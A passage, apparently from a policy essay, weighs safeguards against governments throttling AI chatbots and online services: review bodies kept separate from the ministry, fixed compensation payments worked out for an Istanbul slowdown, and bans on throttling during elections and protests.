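But the body has to be genuinely separate. The law behind the designation that Lin struck down required Hegseth to consult officials, find in writing that milder measures weren't reasonably available, and notify Congress. The department's rules also required a risk assessment. Most of this work took place inside the department, after Hegseth had announced the outcome. The government's records did not show which milder measures it had considered.

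Compensation depends on whether courts recognise the harm. In August 2021 the Russian digital rights group Roskomsvoboda sued on behalf of 23 users over the slowing of Twitter. The court dismissed the case because it considered their rights unaffected. A fixed payment would avoid this problem, since users wouldn't have to prove a loss. At 10 lira per person per day, the March 2025 slowdown in Istanbul, a city of about 16 million people, would have cost around 280 million lira, or €5.3 million. Having to pay that much might make a regulator check its evidence before slowing a chatbot, but it probably wouldn't deter a government worried about losing power, which could use taxpayers' money.

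A ban on throttling during elections would be easier for outsiders to check than most of these safeguards, because election dates are public. A penalty could pause when a national campaign began and resume after the vote. A company might delay compliance to benefit from the pause, but the government would lose little. Protests are harder to cover because large countries have them almost every day, so a ban on throttling during any protest would leave hardly any time for a lawful penalty. A narrower rule could ban throttling only in the affected city for a few days. The government would probably still want an exception for containing a dangerous AI model, and officials could misuse that exception to slow a chatbot that protesters were relying on.
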